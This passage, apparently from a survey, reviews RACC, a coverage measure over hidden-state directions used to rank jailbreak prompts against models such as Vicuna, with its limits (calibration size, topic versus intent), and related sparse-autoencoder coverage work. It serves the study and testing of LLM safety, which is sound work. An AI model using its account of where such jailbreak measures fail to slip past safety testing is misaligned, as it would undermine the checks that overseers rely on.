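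The number of calibration prompts matters too. With ten, successful jailbreak prompts raised Vicuna's coverage by 0.7% and paraphrases raised it by 1.0%, so the measure failed at its main task of distinguishing jailbreaks from paraphrases. With 100, jailbreaks raised coverage by 10.2% and paraphrases by 2.8%. Ten prompts can define at most nine directions once the average is subtracted, which is probably too few to separate many kinds of harm.

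Even with 100 prompts, the directions can reflect a prompt's topic more than its intent. In one suite, the prompt that raised pairwise coverage most was a seemingly harmless question about how the model protects user data from hackers. It activated 24 concepts together, or 276 pairs. The directions come from differences among harmful prompts, and the procedure does not explicitly compare harmful prompts with harmless ones.

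All the tests used models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. RACC requires access to hidden states, which companies usually don't provide for models offered only through an online interface. The experiments ranked existing prompts and didn't use RACC to decide which mutants a fuzzer should keep.

Two other papers from 2026 also measure coverage over something other than raw neurons. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's attention to check which written requirements a program's tests cover, but it doesn't look for new activations. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a coverage criterion for activations. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. For each text, it takes a feature's highest value over all tokens, so a feature that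 appears in only one word isn't diluted by the rest of the text. Coverage is the share of relevant features active in a reference dataset that a new dataset also activates.

They are meant for choosing training data. Coverage had a correlation of 0.95 with a model's performance after training, and 2,000 examples written to activate missing features worked about as well as 300,000 from an earlier method. A fuzzer could also use a list of missing features, but the study did not test whether this would find faults.

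The autoencoder learns its features without a list of harms, so its features might represent dangers that RACC's calibration prompts omit. But Li and colleagues used a language model to select the features relevant to each task. If a tester skipped that selection and counted every feature, harmless instructions would probably raise coverage a great deal, as they do with raw neurons.
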